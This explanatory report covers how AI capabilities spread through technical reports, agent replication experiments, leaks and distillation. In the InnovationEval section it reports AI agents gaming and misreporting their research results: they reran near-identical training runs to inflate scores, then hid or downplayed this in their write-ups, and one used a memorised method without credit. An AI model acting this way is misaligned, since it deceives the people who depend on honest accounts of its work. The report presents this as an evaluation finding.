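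Meta's report on Llama 3 gave rough shares of the training data by subject, including 17 percent code. Its model card for Llama 4 (2025) lists only types of sources, such as licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's conversations with Meta AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) and OpenAI's for GPT-5 (2025) are similarly general, listing public web pages, data from other companies, and material from users and paid workers. A rival can't reconstruct a mixture from such lists. Türkoğlu's survey suggests that disclosures this general are normal, even for open-weight models.

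### Reasons for silence

Competition is the most straightforward reason to hide details of training data. Penedo and colleagues say that developers often treat their methods of selecting data as "closely guarded trade secrets", and the experiments above show why. This reason applies most strongly to filtering methods and finished datasets, and only weakly to the names of well-known public sources, because rivals already have those sources.

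Copyright gives developers a reason to hide the names of their data sources, and Schmidt suspected it was behind OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's data. When Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in 2023, their complaint cited the first Llama paper, which had listed a collection of copyrighted books called Books3. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle other authors' claims over pirated books. A developer facing such costs might keep its sources secret even if they were useless to competitors. But copyright doesn't explain why developers also withhold their rules for filtering web pages.

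Privacy is mainly an argument against releasing the text itself, not a table of proportions, which contains no information about any individual. Web data contains personal details, and cleaning it thoroughly is hard. For Olmo 3's academic PDFs, the Allen Institute used language models to find sensitive information and judge whether each type of document was meant for the public. The rules allowed a conference paper to name its author's employer but excluded bank statements. This step removed 4.9 percent of the documents.

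Secrecy also makes test results harder to trust, because outsiders can't check private training data for test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found complete sets of test questions in public training data, and removing them noticeably lowered scores in some cases.

### How valuable the secret is

Shlegeris writes that open-weight developers keep their data mixtures secret but that this isn't very important. This seems to contradict the experiments, but here too he is judging what would help make AI safer, not what would help a competitor. In the same passage, he lists "worse data" among the handicaps of open-weight models, so he evidently thinks data affects capability. (Data choices can also matter for safety, for example when developers filter out hazardous text.)

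Whether data is the most valuable undisclosed detail depends on what a team would otherwise train on. A good data method could save a great deal of compute for a team that would otherwise use poorly filtered text. But such methods are now public, so another developer's secret is worth only the difference between its data and the best public data, which outsiders can't measure.

A competent team can also search for its own mixture cheaply. The Allen Institute's rule of thumb is to train five tiny models for each category of text, or 120 for 24 topics. At 3 billion tokens each, they need

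120 × 6 × 30 million × 3 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^19 operations

which is less than a hundredth of a percent of what it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3. The team also made about 80 short runs to compare maths sources. If each used 10 billion tokens and the 7-billion-weight model, they took about 3 percent as much compute as that pretraining run. The main costs are probably the staff, the software and the labour of collecting and processing text. A published recipe therefore saves a leading laboratory some experiments, but may save an inexperienced team from training on much worse data.

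### Expert data and training environments

Some of the most useful post-training material isn't on the web. Developers pay programmers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write problems, model answers and marking guides. They also build or buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result. A coding environment might contain a project with a bug, tools for editing the files, and tests that pass once the model fixes the bug.

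A developer can report that it used thousands of these environments, but readers would still have to build their own. Each needs a realistic task, working software and a check that the model can't easily cheat. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Simpler tasks are easier to share. The Allen Institute published about 100,000 problems for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, covering maths, code, instruction following and general conversation.

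Training on a stronger model's answers can replace some of this work. But Epoch AI argues that developers who do this will probably still need their own environments, because a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many settings. A well-funded rival can buy similar work from outside suppliers, but a small group may be unable to afford the tasks even if it fully understands the method.

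## Experiments on how far a written description helps AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can edit code, run it, read the results and try again. Agents let researchers measure by experiment how much a written description of a method helps. EleutherAI's volunteers had the GPT-3 paper when they built their model, and nobody can find out how they would have done without it. But researchers can give three copies of an agent the same chips and the same time, with no description for the first, a short one for the second and a full one for the third. If they repeat this often enough to average out chance, any difference in the results comes from the description.

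A weakness of this design is that the model's training data may have included the method, so even the copy given no description may have learned something about it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a method made public after the model's training data ends, but only a few experiments do.

### The speedrunning benchmark

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and train until the model's loss on web text falls to 3.28. In about a year they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Every record comes with its code, so researchers can compare an agent's work with a known answer.

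The team, mostly at Meta, turned these records into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It works either without help or with hints in one or more of three forms:

- Pseudocode: the change laid out in steps, much like a program.
- Text: a description of the change in ordinary prose.
- Mini-paper: a short imitation of a research paper about the change.

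DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old is the training time of the starting record, t_new is that of the next human record, and t_agent is the agent's. If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8, and the agent gets down to 9.2, it has saved 0.8 of the 2 minutes and scores 40 percent. An agent that doesn't change the code scores zero.

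Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five methods of searching for a solution. Some methods made many separate attempts and kept the best, while others repeatedly improved or debugged earlier attempts. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. The table gives the range of average scores across the five search methods.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
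|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode and text | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 percent. The best score was 46 percent, which o3-mini reached with all three hints. The hints therefore raised its score by at least 26 points, and this gain measures how much capability they transferred. By that measure, text or a mini-paper alone gave o3-mini little or nothing in most cases. This matters for technical reports because they look much more like the mini-papers than like the pseudocode.

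Longer descriptions didn't always help. Adding prose to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in nine of ten comparisons. R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code, but all three hints together raised its score to as much as 41 percent. Two recipients of roughly similar ability can evidently benefit very differently from the same description.

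These agents fell far short of a competent engineer on one record, in which a contestant sped up training by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, puts the speed-up at 30 percent and counts it among the contest's relatively shallow improvements, since it was essentially a switch to a ready-made library. o3-mini recovered only a tenth of that speed-up, and that share fell to 6 percent when Zhao's team gave it a blog post explaining the tool with examples.

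The agents also had trouble building on their own work. In most of the experiment, each task began from a human record. In a harder version, o3-mini started each task from the code it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. Anyone who follows a multi-stage recipe faces the same difficulty, because a small fault in one stage carries into the next.

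The hints were in some ways more helpful than a real report, since their writers had the finished code and described only the changes that mattered. A real report may omit an essential setting or include useless steps. But all four models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### What later agents find without a description

By March 2026 contestants had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. These figures multiply to roughly the total speedup. On a logarithmic scale, the ideas taken directly account for a little over half of it, so even human experts got most of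 their speedup from other people's publications.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and all four used or adapted existing ideas. It is hard to tell how much the agents contributed, because the contest's history doesn't show how closely people directed them or how many attempts failed. In a later note, METR (2026) adds that people tend to report the successes.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran more systematic tests on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), the initial weights and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The better agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the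 human baseline of 2,990 at the time.

Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments had produced few new ideas, and the company suspected that they were focusing too much on other contestants' submissions. It therefore cut off their internet access for the experiments in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. It made 153 runs with 18 models, giving each run eight H200 chips for up to about eight days. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record by then was 2,600. They knew that a better method existed but had no description of it.

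Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. Its share of the gap is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82 percent

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12% | 1.1 |
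| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8 percent of the gap, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising run of each model. The unequal running times also favour some models, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared all the models on equal budgets.

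These results limit how much a description could have added. Given the human record, Fable 5 could have gained at most the remaining 126 steps and saved the week it spent searching. GPT-5.5 could have gained up to 634 steps if it were able to use the description. As in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", publication seems to help agents most when they can apply an idea but not find it themselves.

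But Fable 5 had more than an existence proof. Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the literature, which the models had presumably learned from their training data. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much the same in other AI research tasks. Of the 252 agent solutions it examines, 111 simply stacked established techniques, and only three were novel after human review.

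Agents can also apply a published idea in a neighbouring field. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. In four of five runs, Fable 5 began training on shrunken images and enlarged them later. This trick is standard in contests on the larger ImageNet dataset, but it does not appear in the public records of this contest.

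### InnovationEval: finding a method or reading about it

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, comes closer to measuring the value of publication. It uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers published SDPO earlier that year, too late for it to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

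*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which each agent had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The agent had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret them and decide when to stop. It had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's.

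Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, Sol's share fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real progress. Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title, lists its share as 2 percent.

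Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score higher by luck. Their working shows they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats at all. In their write-ups, both agents also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the older work they drew on.

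Two newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Remembered from training | Highest score of all, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Remembered from training | Tried SDPO, gave up after several poor results, and fell short |
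| Claude Fable 5 | Full text of the paper | Below SDPO |

Astra got its score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned it in its account of the work. Owen and Bye think its score came mostly from memory. They conclude that AI research is still held back by carrying out ideas as well as by having them.

### What the comparison can and can't show

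The fairest comparison is between the two Fable 5 runs, which differed only in whether the model had the paper. Without it, Fable 5 achieved about 2 percent of the gain, and adding the paper produced some but not all of the remaining 98 percent. The comparison between Sol and Astra is less clear. Astra had more information about SDPO, but it is also a stronger model and might have beaten Sol anyway.

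Fable 5.1's failure is the most informative of the five results. A published success is evidence that a method works, so a replicator whose first attempts fail should suspect a bug and keep looking. Fable 5.1 instead treated its own poor results as a reason to drop the method. Prime Intellect saw weaker agents do the same, taking their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. One model twice dropped a useful technique because of errors in its own code.

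InnovationEval covers only one method so far, and Epoch AI calls the results early. A simpler or better-explained method might transfer almost completely. The results are also weak evidence of how much the SDPO paper helped human researchers, who could have written to its authors or used any code they released. A research paper explains one method at length, while a developer's technical report may cover the same method in a paragraph, so the test probably shows more transfer than most technical reports would achieve.

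The evidence is clearer on which publications help agents most. Agents can often reconstruct a combination of known techniques, as in the optimizer contest, so a report describing one saves them time but may not extend what they can do. A report describing a new method has much more to transfer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test using two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each paper's research question. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

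### If agents supply the missing skill

If an agent can turn a paragraph of a technical report into working code, that paragraph transfers more capability, because readers need less tacit knowledge to use it. Developers would then have reason to treat a one-line description of a training method more like a release of the code.

AI models already do part of the work of training other models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's final result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the post-training script after only a brief prompt. This was easier than replicating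 a model from a report, because the script already existed.

The skills that agents still lack are mostly ones that papers don't describe. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes one researcher's attempts to have agents re-implement a paper given only a link to it. The agents could start work from that instruction, but they had trouble installing a public image model, pursued wrong leads while debugging, and couldn't judge whether the output looked right.

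In Prime Intellect's experiment, almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the best agents differed from the rest in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests before deciding, measured how much results varied by chance, and later retested ideas that had failed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together although each did harm alone. These habits resemble the know-how that Collins's laser builders passed on in person, but anyone can rent a model that has them.

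Agents also let people use ideas from papers they have never heard of. Once a paper enters the training data of a popular model, everyone who uses that model can benefit from the paper's idea. Astra's unacknowledged use of SDPO is an example. The developer who published the idea can't remove it from models that have already learned it, and may not be able to tell that anyone has used it.

Better agents also reduce the value of disclosure because they can more easily do without it. An agent that can rediscover a method in a week saves only a week by reading about it. This effect is already strong for recombinations of known techniques. For new methods like SDPO, agents in late 2026 seem better at using a description than at managing without one, so publication still transfers a lot of capability. This could change quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant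 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Misleading write-ups offer some protection against unskilled recipients. Epoch AI's researchers had to check the agents' results themselves to find out that the claimed successes weren't real. A group without that expertise could spend money on a replication without noticing that it doesn't work.

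### Chips still limit replication

Agents save labour, which is only part of the cost of using a published method. For example, if a small post-training method takes $60,000 of engineers' time and $20,000 of chip time to reproduce, agents that cut the labour cost by 90 percent would reduce the total from $80,000 to $26,000. For a pretraining method that takes the same labour but $2 million of chip time, the same saving would reduce the total by less than 3 percent. Agents should therefore help most with transferring details that are cheap to test, including many post-training methods.

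Realistic tests are already expensive. OpenRSI, which turns open model-development work into research tasks for agents, lists three sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, or roughly $12,000 to $42,000 at $2 per H100-hour. The pretraining task uses models with only about 0.5 to 2.5 billion weights. Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million H100-hours, 66 times as many as the most expensive of these tasks.

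Small experiments are only a partial guide to what works at large scale. Muon, an optimizer invented in the NanoGPT speedrun, later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger. But METR warns that other speedrun tricks may work only at small scale. Even an agent that implements a frontier method perfectly from a report needs a large cluster to find out whether it works at full scale.

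Compute shortages can also make a description more valuable. The agents in Prime Intellect's spring experiment used about 14,000 H200-hours to beat the human baseline by 60 steps, or 2 percent. In August, Fable 5 closed 41 percent of the gap in a day, then needed another week on eight chips to double that. Agents often make up for weak judgement by running more experiments. A report that gives the winning settings lets them skip many of those experiments, so an owner with few chips may gain more from it than an owner with many.

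Good agents would probably most help groups with moderate compute and few engineers. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI much more time than it would have saved Meta. With such agents, a volunteer group could manage without published code, but it would still need someone to lend it chips.

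## Leaked weights, leaked code and copied outputs

A developer decides what goes into its technical reports, but capability can also spread when files leak or when customers train their own models on the answers they pay for. Someone with a leaked file or a large collection of answers may not need the details that a report leaves out. How much capability spreads this way depends on what others obtain and what was already public.

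### LLaMA: first the paper, then the weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7 to 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the share of the training data that came from each of seven public sources, how many times training went through each one, the dimensions of every model, and the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. The 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single chip.

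Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to take down a copy. Anyone who downloaded LLaMA had the model itself, while the leaks about GPT-4 that summer contained only descriptions.

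Two teams tried to rebuild LLaMA from the paper, and their results show what people could have done without the leak. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) recreated the training data. Meta had described each source in about a paragraph, so they had to guess which snapshots of the web it had used and how it had trained its filter for good pages. They then trained a 7-billion-weight model that scored 4.1 points lower than Meta's on a broad set of tests. They attributed the gap to uncertainty about the data and to their supercomputer's older chips, which forced them to use a lower learning rate.

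OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (May 2023) used the RedPajama data with Meta's published settings and newer chips. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.55, against 0.53 for Meta's. The two teams used different tests, but this result suggests that the gaps in Meta's description of its data did little harm. At this size, a competent team with the necessary compute could build a comparable model from Meta's paper.

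Anyone who had the weights could use the models without repeating that compute. Touvron and colleagues give the chip time for each final training run, and the last column converts it to dollars at $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | A100 chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | $165,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 135,168 | $270,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 530,432 | $1.1 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | $2.0 million |

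Developing the models took 2,048 chips for about five months, or about 7.5 million chip-hours, roughly four times as many as the final training runs. A reader of the paper could skip many of Meta's experiments but still had to do a final training run, while someone with the weights could skip both.

### Alpaca: an assistant for under $600

Ten days after the leak, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that the smallest LLaMA could be turned into an assistant for less than $600. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. For less than $500, they had text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold through its online service, write 52,000 more in the same style. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples for three hours on eight A100 chips, which cost less than $100. The fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of what Meta had used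 to pretrain the model.

Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the models were equally capable, since the test was small and the judges had built one of them. Alpaca also made factual mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. But the result shows that a capable base model needs very little further training to behave like a commercial assistant.

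The Stanford team probably didn't need the leak, because academics could apply to Meta for access. The team followed Meta's licence and asked for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. The leak let people whom Meta would have turned down repeat the team's work for the same price. They could also leave out the content filter and watermark that the team had added to its public demonstration.

Taori and colleagues published their recipe and data, and argued that also releasing the weights would add little risk because the recipe was so simple. That is right for readers who already had LLaMA, but the recipe was of little use to others until they could get a base model of similar quality.

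The leak gave people without a large cluster a 7-billion-weight model two or three months before OpenLLaMA did. It probably saved them more time with the 65-billion-weight model, which neither team rebuilt and which takes 12 times as much compute to train.

### The exposure of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs on a programmer's computer, sends requests to a Claude model over the internet, and carries out the actions specified in the model's responses, such as editing a file or running a test. Engineers call this kind of program a harness. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages, with its code scrambled to make it hard to read.

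On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a file that can be used to convert the scrambled code back into the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that copies of the whole program were on GitHub within hours. The program had nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data or credentials were exposed.

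SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the code revealed how the agent is organised, connects to its tools and carries out tasks. The code also exposed possible future features, including Kairos and autoDream, according to *Inside Claude Code*. But it did not include Claude's weights, training data or training methods. Claude Code is a tool for reaching Anthropic's models, as heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* explains, and those models run on servers elsewhere. Someone who copied the program still had to pay for Claude or connect another model.

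*Inside Claude Code* counts more than 40,000 copies of the leaked code made before Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic had GitHub take down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic soon narrowed its claims to just under a hundred.

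The best-documented reuse is Claw-Code, a version of the core program in another programming language. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin made it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's files. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* raises legal questions, including whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. In any case, an AI agent can now produce a rewrite faster than a company can get the original taken down.

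No one is known to have measured a competing product before and after the leak. The Decoder wrote that competitors now had a blueprint, but this is commentary. The closest thing to evidence is *Harness Engineering* (September 2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents. It found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its terms for hooks, the points where users can attach their own scripts. Codex also had a permission check much like one of Claude Code's.

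The study does not link these similarities to the leak. A plugin format has to be public for anyone to write plugins, so OpenAI could have adopted it from the documentation. The permission check is more likely to have been copied from the leak, but OpenAI could have designed it independently or learned about it by using the product.

Competitors also had other harnesses to learn from. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that the command-line version of Codex is open source. Qwen Code, the agent for Alibaba's models, began as a modified copy of Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). The leak probably saved competitors some guesswork about Anthropic's particular choices and gave them early notice of its plans.

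Sales figures would be hard to interpret too. In July Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Claude Code because of an alleged back door, which Anthropic described as a necessary security feature (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*). *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names products from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu that stood to benefit. If sales of those products grew after July, the warning might explain the growth better than the leak.

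### How distillation works

Alpaca's makers got their training examples by buying answers from OpenAI's model, with no leaked file from the company. This was a simple case of distillation. The distiller sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and discards the bad answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. The student can learn to behave like the teacher even if the distiller knows nothing about how the teacher was trained.

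Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and they have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. They can train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ p(t) × log q(t)

where p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.4. The developer can teach the student both numbers at once. An outsider who sees only the finished text gets one of the two words, and needs many samples to learn that the other is almost as likely.

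DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, shows how well text alone can work. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with these results, as given by Epoch AI:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
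| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(MATH is a set of maths problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.)

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on the harder AIME. The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, although R1 is much larger, with 671 billion weights in total.

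Training a model on R1's answers also worked better than repeating R1's training method on a model of the same size. With reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored only 47 on AIME in DeepSeek's experiment and 50 in the DAPO paper.

Distillation also took little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. By the usual approximation, training the 32-billion-weight student on that much text takes

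6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

which is less than a four-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. This leaves out the cost of generating the answers, and of pretraining the Qwen model in the first place. DeepSeek also had unlimited access to R1's full reasoning, which customers of most commercial reasoning models don't get.

### The allegations of February 2026

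On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other models' answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
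| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this restriction through resellers who controlled many accounts. It identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

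This account comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls the evidence strong. Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each company gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion, which is less than a third of what it takes to distill R1. DeepSeek's requests for grades could still have been useful, because a developer can use grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

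Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It concludes that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to chips, since distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely, and points out that their researchers are innovative. Public information isn't enough to determine how large a role distillation plays. The companies' published methods support Toner's view, since DeepSeek did not get its latent attention or its way of balancing experts from American developers.

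Anthropic also warns that students are unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A distiller who collects answers about coding gets few examples of refusals, so the student may learn the skill without the limits on its use. This matters most if the distiller releases the student's weights, because a malicious user could run the model without training anything.

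### Responses from companies and Congress

Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation in its traffic. A single request may look ordinary, so these systems search for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. The company says it has also tightened checks on the kinds of account that distillers exploit most, and begun sharing technical warning signs with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

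Stricter checks also catch innocent customers. Researchers distill commercial models for legitimate reasons, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Companies generally object when someone uses their models' outputs to build a competing product, which their terms of service forbid. Toner describes this as a breach of contract, and says using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

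The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the issue in April 2026, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Toner advised Congress to favour measures such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, which also help against other threats. A narrow campaign against distillation could distract from the theft of weights, methods and data. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Shortly before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

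### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation could let a developer come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The tenfold figure matters because many of the companies trying to catch up are about that far behind in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

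The R1 students' scores seem to support a larger figure, but Epoch AI distrusts such results because the compute saved by distillation varies so much between tests. Without distillation, the students would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach their MATH scores. A developer can copy a narrow skill with very little compute, but needs more to match the teacher on every kind of task.

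Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens was only partly due to distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they imitate, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But reductions in tokens or weights don't translate directly into compute saved. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and its conclusion a weak guess.

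It gives several reasons for expecting a limit:

- Small students can't hold everything that a large teacher can do.
- Distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse elsewhere, especially on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.
- Leading developers can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers.
- Distillers probably still have to pay for their own training environments and reinforcement learning.

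Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^25. If distillation makes the follower's training four times as efficient, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, and the leader still has 2.5 times as much. The leader has also had time to start on its next model, because the follower can't distill a model before it has access to it.

### Why providers hide reasoning text

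A reasoning model's working is better training material than its final answer. The answer "204" to a maths problem gives a student model one thing to imitate, while several pages of working show it how to break the problem down, check a step and recover from a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum describes reasoning text as a prime target for unauthorised distillation. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, partly for competitive reasons, and by mid-2026 Anthropic and Google no longer showed theirs either, according to *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense*.

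Hiding a model's reasoning seems to offer only weak protection. *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense* summarises two 2026 studies in which researchers still obtained much of the training value of hidden reasoning. Providers can close particular gaps, but they can't make a correct, well-explained answer useless for training while keeping it useful to customers. Alpaca had already shown in 2023 that a student model can learn a good deal from ordinary answers.

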